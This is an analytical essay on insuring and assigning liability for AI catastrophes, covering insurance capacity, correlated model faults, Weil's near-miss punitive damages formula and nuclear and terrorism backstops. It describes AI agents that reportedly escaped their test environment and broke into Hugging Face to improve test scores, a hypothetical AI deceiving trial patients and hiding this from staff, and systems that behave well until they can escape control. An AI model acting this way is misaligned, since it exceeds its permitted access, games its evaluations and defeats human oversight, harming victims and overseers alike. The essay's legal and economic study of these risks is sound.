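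Without this cover, a developer with $200 billion would have to pay for a $10 billion disaster itself, which would give it more reason to take care than a policy whose premium didn't reflect its risk. A small developer would still be judgment-proof, and its victims would have no liability insurer to collect from. Their own health, life and property insurance might cover part of their losses, but the developer would bear that cost only if those insurers could sue it and collect.

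## How large an AI loss the insurance market can bear

The $50 million ceiling on specialty AI policies is far below what insurers sell to some other industries. Trout finds that the largest policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, cover a few billion dollars. Some companies combine several policies to get more coverage, up to a maximum that Trout puts at $20 billion. Insurers have had decades to study planes and reactors, so $20 billion is best treated as an upper limit for AI developers, who could probably buy less today.

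### What sets the limit

An insurer pays claims from its premiums and, in a bad year, from its surplus, which is what it owns minus what it owes. American property and casualty insurers, which cover things such as cars, buildings and lawsuits, had a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion, according to the 2023 industry report that Trout cites. Most of that money already backs ordinary policies, so only a small part of it could cover AI losses.

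Regulators limit how much cover an insurer can sell on a given amount of capital. Insurers in the European Union must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. American regulators set the requirement with a formula based on an insurer's investments, reserves and premiums, plus a separate amount for hurricanes and earthquakes. Many states also forbid an insurer to retain more than 10% of its surplus in any one risk. An insurer with a $5 billion surplus could therefore retain up to $500 million of a developer's policy, and it would take 40 such insurers to provide $20 billion.

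Reinsurance lets an insurer sell more coverage than it could bear alone. It might sell a $2 billion policy, keep $500 million of the risk and pay reinsurers to take the rest. Reinsurers can afford to do this because they hold largely unrelated risks from all over the world. For example, a hurricane in Florida doesn't make an earthquake in Japan more likely. A faulty AI model, however, could cause losses in both places at the same time.

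Insurers rely heavily on most policyholders not claiming at once. Trout estimates from premiums that American property and casualty policies provide $30–45 trillion of cover in total, or 27 to 41 times the surplus that backs them.

The insurance industry as a whole can bear a much larger loss than any one company can insure against. Natural disasters cost insurers worldwide roughly $140 billion in 2024 without causing a crisis. Insurers could probably survive a $100 billion AI disaster if the losses were spread across many thousands of policies. But the losses from another $16 trillion pandemic would be more than 14 times the entire surplus of American insurers.

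### Ten thousand policies and one fault

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses for up to $1 million each against errors by their AI agents, and each business has a 1% chance of claiming the full amount in a given year. If the errors are unrelated, the insurer expects 100 claims, costing $100 million. The standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10 claims ($10 million), so total claims will rarely exceed $130 million.

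Now suppose that all 10,000 businesses use the same model, and the only danger is a fault in it that has a 1% chance each year of triggering every policy. The expected cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $10 billion in the other.

| | Unrelated errors | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims | $100 million | $100 million |
| Standard deviation | About $10 million | About $1 billion |
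| Money needed to survive all but the worst year in 200 | About $127 million | $10 billion |
| Break-even premium per policy | About $10,200 | $100,000 |

The premiums are based on investors wanting a 10% annual return on the capital they put at risk, and leave out expenses and interest. With a shared fault, almost all of the premium pays for capital that goes unused in most years. Few businesses would pay $100,000 for a 1% chance of collecting $1 million, so the market could fail even if everyone knew the exact odds.

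The real market lies between the two columns. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 80% of deployments depend on three model providers. If the 10,000 policies were split evenly among three models with unrelated faults, the insurer would have about a 3% chance each year of losing at least $3.3 billion. The faults may be related, though, because an attack that works on one company's model often works on another's.

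Solvency rules can miss this kind of risk. If the chance of the shared fault were 0.4% instead of 1%, it would be rarer than the one-in-200-year loss that the European standard covers, so the standard would not by itself require the insurer to hold any capital against it. The insurer could collect premiums for decades and then go bankrupt when the fault occurred. Like an underfunded developer, it would be judgment-proof and would have reason to give too little attention to the worst outcome.

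### Berliner's nine tests

To judge whether they can cover a new risk, insurers often use nine tests that Baruch Berliner published in 1982. Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) applied them to generative AI in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, a report for the Geneva Association. The table paraphrases their assessment.

| Test | What insurers need | The difficulty with generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses that happen by chance | Without systematic validation, it is hard to tell whether failures are random |
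| Maximum possible loss | A worst case they can pay | Bad code could disrupt services on a massive scale |
| Average loss | A manageable typical claim | Fines and damage to reputations may be large |
| Loss frequency | Enough claims to estimate the odds | Data are scarce, but should be sufficient in the medium term |
| Information | Little that the customer knows and they don't | They struggle to check the systems and how customers manage them |
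| Premiums | A price that covers the risk and that customers can afford | Uncertainty raises the price, especially for small firms |
| Limits | Cover large enough to be useful | They may be unwilling to offer high limits |
| Public policy | Cover that society accepts | Paying for harmful or biased content may be unacceptable |
| Legality | Settled law | Copyright, liability and AI law are still changing |

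The Geneva Association's (2025) summary of the report singles out three problems: the maximum possible loss, the average loss and the information gap. CSIS cites the same assessment but lists loss frequency instead of average loss. It also puts the number of tests that AI is close to failing at five in one place and six in another.

The Geneva Association's version is more convincing for everyday business losses, because insurers should soon have many claims to study. For catastrophic losses, frequency also belongs on the list, because insurers will never see enough catastrophes to estimate the odds from experience. Jia and colleagues assessed the risks to businesses that use AI, not the risk that a frontier model causes a disaster, and they acknowledge that the ratings are subjective.

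Insurers can still cover a risk that fails a test of insurability. They covered early satellites with very little loss data, although they charged a lot for it. Insurers can also narrow the information gap, and Jia and colleagues suggest writing model audits, outside certification and reporting duties into policies. CSIS thinks closing the gap would make all the other failures easier to fix, but that is doubtful for the maximum loss. An insurer that understood the shared model perfectly would still owe $10 billion if the fault occurred, unless it had used that knowledge to sell fewer policies to businesses that relied on the model.

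### What frontier developers hold

In 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had arranged about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. A second person familiar with the policy thought the true amount was much lower, according to a repost of the news story, *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*. The repost also quotes Kevin Kalinich of Aon, a large insurance broker, who said insurers "don't yet have enough capacity" for model developers. He said insurers can't afford for one developer's mistake to become a correlated loss.

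If the $300 million figure is right, OpenAI had 1.5% of the coverage that Trout thinks the market can assemble for one company. Such a low limit also gives insurers little reason to reduce the risk of catastrophe, because they lose the same $300 million whether a disaster costs $1 billion or $1 trillion. In the running example, a $50 million precaution cuts the chance of a $10 billion loss from 2% to 1%. This lowers the insurers' expected payout by only $3 million, so they would not offer a discount close to the cost of the precaution.

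Anthropic has already had a loss larger than OpenAI's reported cover. In 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement came to about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 books. Anthropic's insurance did not pay the full amount, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026), and EconoFact notes that it is unclear how much the company is paying from its own funds. Nobody was physically hurt, but the case shows how one company's conduct can produce many claims at once.

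In the prospectus it filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26, 2026, Anthropic warned that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for the harm an AI incident could cause (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It also warned that the insurance industry as a whole may lack the expertise and capacity to cover such harm, according to EconoTimes. Companies list every danger they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from investor lawsuits, so the warning is poor evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. It is better evidence about the insurance, because Anthropic knows what it has bought. The company may also be new to buying insurance on this scale, since its advertisement for a *Head of Insurance & Business Risk* sought someone to build the function "from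 the ground up".

The wording of developers' policies may matter as much as their size. Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. The last exclusion could apply to an attack on a power grid, even though the families of patients who died in the resulting blackout would have a fairly promising lawsuit. Policies also limit what the insurer pays for a single mistake, however many people sue over it. If that limit is $5 million and one mistake leads to 50 lawsuits, the insurer pays at most $5 million in total.

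Insurance adds little to what the richest developers could pay. Even $20 billion of cover would have equalled only about a sixth of the cash and short-term investments that Anthropic held in June. The same policy would greatly increase what a small developer could pay, but small developers are the least likely to be able to afford it.

### Why captives add no outside money

A developer that can't buy enough insurance can set aside its own money. According to The Decoder, OpenAI was considering doing this with some of the roughly $60 billion it had raised from investors. Large companies often set money aside through a captive, an insurer they own that mainly covers them. The parent pays premiums to the captive, which holds the money and pays claims.

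Suppose a developer with $30 billion puts $5 billion of it into a captive and then causes a $40 billion loss. Victims can collect $5 billion from the captive and $25 billion from the developer, the same $30 billion they could have collected without the captive. If the developer had instead bought $5 billion of cover from an outside insurer, victims could have collected $35 billion minus the premium.

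A captive insurer can still help victims if the developer goes bankrupt, because suppliers and lenders would find it harder to claim money reserved for insured losses. It can also buy reinsurance, but then the outside money comes from the reinsurer, which has the same worries about correlated losses as any other reinsurer.

Captives do little to make a developer more careful, because their managers answer to the developer and are unlikely to refuse to cover a model it wants to release. Trout would therefore bar developers from meeting any future insurance requirement with a captive that insures only its parent.

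### Limits in the billions by 2030

Trout and 36 co-authors are more optimistic. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (July 2026), they predict that by 2030 businesses could buy insurance that explicitly covers AI, with limits in the billions. The co-authors include people from insurers, Aon, OpenAI and Anthropic, though they don't necessarily all agree with every claim. Trout and several others work for AIUC, which would benefit if the prediction came true.

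Coverage limits would have to double about every nine months to grow from $50 million to $2 billion by the end of 2030. No single insurer has to provide the whole amount, which makes that growth more plausible. Large companies buy cover in a tower, a stack of policies from different insurers in which each policy pays after the one below it runs out. Twenty insurers could provide $2 billion by taking on $100 million each.

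Trout and colleagues attach demanding conditions. Insurers would have to share incident data, agree on standards and policy wording, and model how one fault could spread through many customers. They would also have to price cover differently, because the length of the tasks that agents can complete is doubling roughly every four months, and last year's claims would come from systems that customers no longer use. Trout and colleagues therefore want insurers to test each agent before covering it, much as some cyber insurers test a customer's defenses. They point out that insurers cooperated to found Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the hazards of electricity, then a new technology.

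Testing could make ordinary errors much easier to price. Insurers would learn less from it about a rare fault that thousands of agents share, especially one that appears only under unusual conditions. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses from such faults for now, including those caused by the failure of the company that supplies the underlying model. They expect the most extreme risks, such as biological weapons and loss of control, to need other arrangements, including mutuals and catastrophe bonds.

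The forecast is therefore compatible with Anthropic's warning, because the forecast mainly concerns businesses that use AI agents, while Anthropic was describing a catastrophe. Policy limits of several hundred million dollars by 2028, with reinsurers openly accepting AI risk, would suggest that the forecast was on course, as would premiums that fell noticeably when a customer's agent did well in testing. For catastrophic risk, it would matter more if insurers stopped excluding failures of the underlying model. In the example with 10,000 policies, an insurer that kept that exclusion would owe nothing when the shared fault occurred, however high its limits.

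## Punitive damages for near-misses

Some losses would be too large for anyone to pay, so Weil proposes charging developers for the risk earlier, when a system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse. The developer would pay the victims ordinary compensation, plus punitive damages based on the disaster that could have happened.

Weil's usual example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It has trouble recruiting patients honestly, so it tricks and pressures people into taking part and hides this from the staff. A hundred patients each suffer $100,000 of harm. Suppose the jury finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost was $2 billion, so Weil would award each patient $20 million on top of the $100,000.

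### The formula

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for one plaintiff's punitive damages, S:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

N is the expected uninsurable harm, calculated by multiplying the chance of each catastrophe that nobody could pay for by its cost, then adding the results. CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages, and CT is the total compensable harm expected from the developer's conduct. A plaintiff whose damages are a tenth of CT therefore starts with a tenth of N.

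The last fraction increases the award for plaintiffs whose injuries are more closely related to the catastrophe. EP is an elasticity that measures how much precautions against the plaintiff's injury also reduce the uninsurable risk of catastrophe. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the uninsurable risk, EP is 1. If they cut that risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average elasticity across all the compensable harms.

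Suppose N is $600 million, and a system causes $5 million of harm by deceiving people and another $5 million by making arithmetic mistakes. The elasticity is 1 for the deception and 0.2 for the mistakes, so the average is 0.6. The victims of the deception share $500 million in punitive damages (600 × ½ × 1 ÷ 0.6), and the victims of the mistakes share $100 million (600 × ½ × 0.2 ÷ 0.6).

The elasticities affect only how the plaintiffs divide the money. If all the victims suffered the same kind of injury, EP equals EA and the fraction is 1, even if preventing that injury would do almost nothing to prevent a catastrophe. The total depends mainly on N, which is the hardest number to estimate.

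### What a near-miss has to cost

Suppose a release has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $100 trillion loss, which is an expected cost of $1 billion. The developer pays punitive damages only if a near-miss occurs, so the award has to be larger than $1 billion to make up for the times when no near-miss occurs.

| Chance of a near-miss | Award needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | $5 billion |
| 5% | $20 billion |
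| 1% | $100 billion |

A large developer could pay an award of $5 billion, but one of $100 billion would bankrupt most developers and bring back the problem that Weil set out to solve.

The formula produces these awards only if CT is the harm that the developer should have expected before the release, including the chance of no harm. If a near-miss has a 20% chance of happening and would cause $50 million of harm, CT is $10 million, and the victims receive five times N. But Weil also says that estimating CT means working out how much compensable harm the system has actually done. CT would then be $50 million and the award would be N, or $1 billion, so the developer would expect to pay only $200 million. The clinical trial example has the same problem, since $2 billion is enough only if a near-miss was certain. Courts could correct for this, but juries would then have to estimate the chance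 of a near-miss as well as the chance of a catastrophe.

The sums are much larger for extinction. Weil's post describes a system with a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction. At $10 million per life, N is $80 billion. If a near-miss had a 20% chance, the award would have to be $400 billion, about twice the maximum cash Anthropic could have had after its IPO.

In almost every state, relatives can sue for their own losses when someone dies, but nobody can sue for what the life was worth to the person who died. Weil told AXRP that, taken literally, this rule makes the damages for a quick and painless extinction zero. He doubts that courts would go that far, but wants legislatures to change the rule.

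### Estimating a disaster that didn't happen

Weil suggests using model evaluations to estimate N. For each way a system might cause a catastrophe, evaluators would estimate the chance that it is capable of doing so and the chance that it would do so if capable. Multiplying a 1% chance of the first by a 0.1% chance of the second gives the 1 in 100,000 in the example. Adding up the expected harm from the routes evaluators identify gives a minimum for N, because they will miss some.

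In court, each side would hire experts, and the jury would have to decide whom to believe. If the developer's expert put the risk at one in 10 million and the plaintiffs' expert put it at one in 10,000, the award in the example with a 20% chance of a near-miss could range from $50 million to $50 billion. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) expects courts' estimates to be ad hoc and to vary widely. Developers might then decide that spending on good lawyers would limit their awards more reliably than spending on safety research.

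Weil replies that juries don't have to be accurate, as long as their awards aren't consistently too high or too low, because developers respond to what they expect to pay on average. But this works only if developers can pay the awards in full. Suppose half of juries would award nothing and the other half $10 billion. The average award is $5 billion, as the example requires, but a developer with only $4 billion would expect to pay an average of $2 billion after a near-miss.

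Weil also replies that every policy for reducing AI risk relies on some estimate of the risk. But a regulator can often manage with a much rougher estimate than a jury, which has to choose a specific number to apply Weil's formula. For example, a $1 million precaution that would halve the risk of a $100 trillion loss is worth requiring whether that risk is one in 10,000 or one in 10 million.

Juries would also have to limit their use of hindsight. N is the risk that a reasonable developer would have seen when it trained or deployed the system, given what it knew or should have known. Weil thinks the way a system failed can help show what its developer should have known, but warns juries not to infer too much from the failure.

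The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a fixed formula that would raise damages with the number of items an incident matched on a checklist of ways AI could kill everyone. Weil considers the formula's weights arbitrary and says many of the items don't have yes-or-no answers. He would accept a better formula if a legislature enacted one. Even a crude formula might be worth having, because developers can take damages into account only if they can roughly predict them.

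### Malice, recklessness and the Constitution

Weil wants to drop the usual requirement of malice or recklessness, so that courts could award punitive damages for ordinary negligence and under strict liability, where the developer may have done nothing wrong. He argues that punitive damages are meant to deter conduct that compensation alone deters too little, and that compensation can deter too little whether or not anyone was malicious.

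Many people think instead that punitive damages express society's disapproval, and so should require serious wrongdoing. Weil doesn't expect courts to change the rule, since they did not adopt a related argument that Shavell and the economist A. Mitchell Polinsky made decades ago. State legislatures could change it, but he admits that their tort reforms almost always make it harder to sue. He would be more hopeful if politicians became frightened enough to consider banning large models, because making developers pay would then look moderate.

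A state legislature can't override the constitutional limits on punitive damages. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), a doctor learned that BMW had repainted his new car without telling him. A jury awarded him $4,000 in compensation, and the Alabama Supreme Court set punitive damages at $2 million, 500 times his loss. The US Supreme Court struck down that award 5–4, according to FindLaw. Besides the ratio of punitive damages to the loss, the Court considers how reprehensible the defendant's conduct was and the civil or criminal penalties for similar conduct.

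In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the court overturned an award of $145 million in punitive damages on $1 million of compensation. It said that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of compensation would be constitutional, and that defendants are entitled to fair notice of how severe a penalty could be. The patients in Weil's example would receive 200 times their losses. At nine times their losses, the 100 patients together would receive $90 million, or 4.5% of the $2 billion that Weil wants the developer to pay.

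Weil replies that some precedents allow high ratios of punitive to compensatory damages, and that a statute announcing the damages in advance might give developers the notice they are due. The most helpful precedent is probably *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), in which the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim millions. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the court explained that the potential harm in such cases was to the plaintiff, and held that juries can't punish a defendant for injuring people outside the lawsuit. Almost all the victims of an AI catastrophe would be outside the lawsuit, and giving developers notice would not change that.

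A legislature might do better not to pay all the money to the plaintiffs. Weil has suggested that some of it go to an AI safety fund. Sharkey (2021) discusses such funds in *Punitive Damages Transformed into Societal Damages* and thinks they have far-reaching implications for constitutional review. A state could also collect the whole charge itself, as a penalty for endangering the public. The Constitution forbids excessive fines too, but the state would at least be acting for everyone the developer had put at risk.

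### Whether insurers could pay the award

Some states, including California and New York, generally bar insurers from paying punitive damages, on the theory that wrongdoers should bear their own punishment. Such a ban strengthens the incentive to take care if the developer can afford the award. But if the developer has only $1 billion, the ban leaves most of a $5 billion award uncollectible and gives insurers no reason to check the developer's work.

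Weil's plan relies on insurers to restrain developers that underestimate the danger, and it assumes that insurers would account for the risk of near-miss awards. A legislature that adopted the plan would therefore have to lift the ban on insuring these awards. It would have a good argument for doing so, because developers would pay the awards for taking a risk, whether or not they had done anything wrong. Insurers would still have to be willing to sell the cover. The $300 million of cover that OpenAI reportedly had in 2025 would pay 6% of a $5 billion award.

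### Warnings that developers suppress or never receive

Liability for near-misses gives a developer a reason to prevent near-misses, which is not quite the same as preventing catastrophes. The formula is meant to account for the difference. If the developer in the example halves the chance of a near-miss from 20% to 10% without making a catastrophe less likely, the award doubles to $10 billion and the developer's expected payment stays at $1 billion. If it halves the chance of a catastrophe instead, its expected payment falls by $500 million.

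This stops working when near-misses become rare enough. A developer that eliminates them saves the whole $1 billion, even if a catastrophe is as likely as before. A developer with $20 billion starts saving once the chance of a near-miss falls below 5%, because the award then exceeds what it can pay. At 1%, it expects to pay only $200 million. Weil proposes concentrating punitive damages on injuries that share a cause with the catastrophe, but that doesn't help when there are no injuries.

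Near-miss damages would also restore developers' incentive to avoid testing, which strict liability is supposed to remove, because the best evidence of N is often the developer's own test results. Ramakrishnan considers this effect of tort liability especially disturbing because society relies on developers to discover the risks.

Weil's definition of N partly answers this objection, because it includes what the developer should have known, so a failure to test would be no defense. But a jury would probably be more willing to award billions if an internal report had predicted a disaster than if the developer had never tested for the risk. Compulsory testing by outsiders would help.

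Some catastrophes might come without any warning, but Weil told AXRP that his scheme doesn't need any near-misses to happen, as long as developers expect that a dangerous system would probably cause one first. He also suggests that even if one system would give no warning, a slightly different one might, so developers would still have a reason to be careful. That is plausible for a system that makes erratic mistakes, but less so for one that behaves well until it can escape control, because small changes might not make it misbehave any sooner.

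### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI models left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' AI models, data and code. According to Ritti (2026), in *OpenAI agent breach strains IP rules built around human conduct*, the incident involved an unauthorized download of private code and data, some of which appeared publicly.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing and a complete record of what the agents had done. OpenAI had agreed to neither by late July, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) reports that Delangue made these requests instead of suing.

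A New York nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI on September 29. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the nonprofit wants a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from accessing computers without authorization. The nonprofit argues that it can sue because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Hugging Face is not a party and the nonprofit isn't asking for damages, so even if it wins, the case won't show how much a jury would award for a near-miss. California's November suit also concerns the summer's hacking.

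Weil's scheme needs a victim who is willing to sue. A company that does business with AI developers may prefer to negotiate, though the prospect of billions in punitive damages might persuade it to sue.

If Hugging Face sued, it might not need Weil's reforms to get some punitive damages. California's anti-hacking law allows them for willful violations if the defendant acted with malice, which can include consciously disregarding other people's rights. The nonprofit alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control and lacked proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. If Hugging Face could prove that, it could reasonably argue malice, but the constitutional limits would still keep the award in proportion to its own losses.

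To use Weil's formula, a jury would need four things:

| Quantity | What the jury would have to establish |
|---|---|
| CP | What the intrusion cost Hugging Face. The $100 million is a request, not a measure of its losses. |
| CT | How much compensable harm OpenAI should have expected from the tests |
| N | The chance that the tests would lead to an uninsurable catastrophe, and its cost |
| EP ÷ EA | How closely this intrusion was related to that catastrophe, compared with the other harms the tests might have caused |

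The last row would matter little if the tests' other likely victims were also companies the agents might break into. For CT, the complaint offers some evidence that such incidents were not rare, listing other intrusions by OpenAI's agents, including one in May into RubyGems, which distributes software packages, and others into Australian government websites. If OpenAI should have thought an intrusion likely, the award would not have to be many times larger than N.

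N is much harder. It would cover the danger from running the tests, but not from later releasing the models. According to the complaint, the agents broke in to get data that would improve their test scores. OpenAI could argue that agents with such a narrow goal were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Weil accepts that a developer with good reason to believe this would have risked little, but doubts that many developers could show they had such a reason. The record that Delangue requested would help an expert assess what else the agents might have done.

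Suppose Hugging Face lost $10 million and OpenAI should have expected a 50% chance of an intrusion on that scale. If the tests carried a one in 10 million chance of a $100 trillion loss, the expected loss (N) is $10 million. Dividing N by 50% gives an award of $20 million, which is twice Hugging Face's loss, a ratio that courts often uphold. If the chance was 1 in 100,000, the award is $2 billion, or 200 times Hugging Face's loss, and an appeals court would very probably reduce it. OpenAI could also avoid such a large award by running fewer of these tests, but developers need them to find out which models are dangerous.

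## What government backstops did for nuclear power and terrorism

Congress has stepped in several times when insurers would not cover a catastrophe on their own, including for nuclear power in 1957 and terrorism in 2002. Both programs still exist, and they provide decades of evidence about what happens when a government backs private insurance.

In the 1950s, utilities and their suppliers did not want to build reactors without a limit on what an accident could cost them. Insurers would cover about $60 million per reactor, but a 1957 government study estimated that the worst accident could cause $7 billion in property damage. That year, the Price-Anderson Act required operators to buy the private insurance, committed the government to cover up to another $500 million, and capped total liability for an accident at the sum of the two, $560 million. In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's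 share with payments from the industry.

### Who would pay for a nuclear accident

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors and enforces the act. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, last updated in 2025, the owner of each reactor site must buy $500 million of private liability insurance. A single pool of insurers sells it, and a site with one reactor pays about $1.1 million a year on average.

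If an accident costs more than $500 million, all the country's reactor owners share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. They pay these "retrospective premiums" only after an accident. With 95 reactors in the scheme, the premiums could raise about $15 billion, and a 5% surcharge would bring the total from both layers to about $16.3 billion, which is also the limit on the industry's liability. Congress would have to decide whether to pay victims anything more, and the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) notes that the law names no source for the money.

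In exchange for the limit on their liability, operators give up most of their legal defenses against claims from a severe release of radiation. Ordinary property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, so everyone knows in advance which insurance pays.

The table traces two accidents through these layers, assuming that each reactor has a different owner.

| Who pays | $10 billion accident | $100 billion accident |
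|---|---|---|
| Private insurers | $500 million | $500 million |
| Owner of the damaged reactor | $100 million | $166 million |
| Owners of the other 94 reactors | $9.4 billion | $15.6 billion |
| Victims, unless Congress helps | Nothing | $83.7 billion |

Victims might have to wait for compensation, because the act limits retrospective premiums to $24.7 million per reactor in any one year. At that rate, the owners could take more than four years to pay for the $10 billion accident.

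The owner whose reactor causes that accident pays only 1% of the loss. In the running example, a $50 million precaution cuts the chance of a $10 billion loss by one percentage point. It would save this owner $1 million in expected retrospective premiums and the other owners $94 million. The industry as a whole therefore has a good reason to pay for the precaution, if owners can make each other take care. A careless owner also stands to lose a reactor, which can be worth billions.

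Retrospective premiums provide only as much money as reactor owners can pay after an accident. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation*, a 2004 report by Congress's auditors, examined this problem for reactors owned by limited liability companies, whose parent companies might not have to pay on their behalf. A bad enough accident could also stop the whole industry from earning money. Every reactor in Japan had shut down by fourteen months after the 2011 Fukushima disaster.

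### What the act has paid

The largest claims under Price-Anderson came from the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses and reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages. Claims and legal costs came to about $71 million, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003. The private insurance, then $140 million, covered all of it. Insurers paid far more, $300 million, under the operator's property cover, according to ProgramBusiness' *III Insurance for Nuclear Accidents*.

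No American accident has reached the second layer, the retrospective premiums. The record is good evidence that the first layer pays quickly, but the second is untested. Fukushima did more than $90 billion of damage to the public, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. Because three reactors released radiation there, the American limit for a similar disaster would be $47.8 billion, about half the loss.

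Critics call the limit a subsidy because reactor owners don't have to insure against anything above it. Estimates of the subsidy's value have fallen. In 1990 Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at about $22 million per reactor per year. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes revised their calculation to $2.3 million in 1998, and the Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000 in 2008.

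All such estimates depend on how likely the worst accidents are. If a reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of a $100 billion accident, the $83.7 billion above the limit has an expected cost of about $840,000 a year, less than the average premium for the private insurance. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, this subsidy is about $8.4 million a year.

### Whether insurance or licensing made reactors safer

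Reactor owners found a way to make each other take care. Nine months after Three Mile Island, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects and grades plants and reports everyone's results to the chief executives. The owners' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, considers those grades when setting premiums for property insurance. Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to less than one by the late 1990s.

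But the NRC also became much stricter after Three Mile Island. It ordered changes to equipment and training and stationed its own inspectors at every plant. The two efforts overlapped for the whole period, so we can't tell from the drop in shutdowns which of them worked.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania provides a better test. INPO had criticized the plant for years, and its owner, Philadelphia Electric, had done little. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then sent the company's board a scathing report, and the top executives soon left. Joseph Rees, who tells this story in his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, thinks INPO's influence depended on the backing of the NRC, which could close the plant.

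The profit motive may also have made reactors safer. In 2014, Catherine Hausman reported that safety had not declined, and had improved on some measures, at reactors that moved from regulated utilities to companies selling power at market prices. Price-Anderson applied to both kinds of owner, so it can't explain the difference. A more likely explanation is that the new owners made money only while their reactors were running, and safety problems lead to shutdowns. That incentive is stronger when a regulator can order the shutdown.

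### How terrorism insurance works

Before September 11, 2001, most commercial property policies covered terrorism without mentioning it, much as general liability policies later covered AI. The attacks cost insurers about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). Reinsurers paid about two-thirds of that. The industry then began to exclude terrorism from coverage.

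The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 (TRIA) requires commercial insurers to offer terrorism cover on broadly the same terms as the rest of the policy. Customers can refuse it, and insurers set the price, subject to state law. In return, the government shares the cost of a large attack.

The program pays only if the Treasury Secretary certifies an act of terrorism. The act must be violent or dangerous, cause damage in the United States, and be part of an effort to coerce the American public or government. It must also cause at least $5 million of property and casualty losses. The government pays nothing until insured losses reach $200 million in a year. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums, and the government then pays 80% of that insurer's remaining losses.

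Suppose an insurer that collected $2 billion in premiums loses $1.4 billion in a terrorist attack. It pays the first $400 million and a fifth of the remaining $1 billion, for a total of $600 million, and the government pays the other $800 million. If no other insurer had losses, the Treasury would have to recover 140% of its payment, or $1.12 billion, through a surcharge on commercial policies across the country. Businesses that had refused terrorism cover would pay the surcharge too.

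The government can choose whether to recover its payments when insurers' own payments exceed a threshold, $58.7 billion in 2026, so taxpayers may bear the cost of the largest attacks. Once insured losses pass $100 billion in a year, neither the government nor an insurer that has met its deductible owes anything more. As under Price-Anderson, victims bear the loss above the limit unless Congress helps.

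Congress created TRIA for three years and has renewed it four times. It now expires at the end of 2027. In June 2026, the House voted 373–15 for a bill that would extend it for another seven years and raise the minimum loss for certification to $10 million, according to IA Magazine's *House Passes Terrorism Insurance Reauthorization*. The Senate passed a different bill on September 28, according to Hemenway (2026), *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*. That bill reached the House a week later, and neither bill had become law by early December.

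### What TRIA changed

Businesses bought more terrorism insurance after TRIA. The share of policies that included it rose from 27% in 2003 to about 60% by 2006 and 76% in 2025. Large properties are less well protected. Only 41% of insured property value had terrorism cover in 2025, down from 51% a year earlier. The cover is cheap. Insurers that charge for it add an average of 2–3% to the premium, and about 31% of the market, measured by premiums, gets it at no extra charge.

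Insurers credit the program for lower prices and higher sales, but both might have happened anyway as years passed without another attack on that scale. A short lapse in the program provides more direct evidence. When TRIA expired at the end of 2014, exclusions that insurers had already filed took effect automatically, and terrorism cover became "effectively unavailable" across the country, according to *Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation*, from the office of Senator Crapo, a sponsor of the renewal. Congress restored the program within two weeks, so nobody found out whether a private market would have developed. Insurers now have AI exclusions on file that they could use just as quickly.

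Jeffrey Brown and colleagues (2004) studied share prices as the bill creating the program moved through Congress. They found mostly negative reactions in the industries it was supposed to help, including construction, real estate and banking. One of their explanations was that investors had already expected the government to rescue those industries after an attack, perhaps more generously than the program would.

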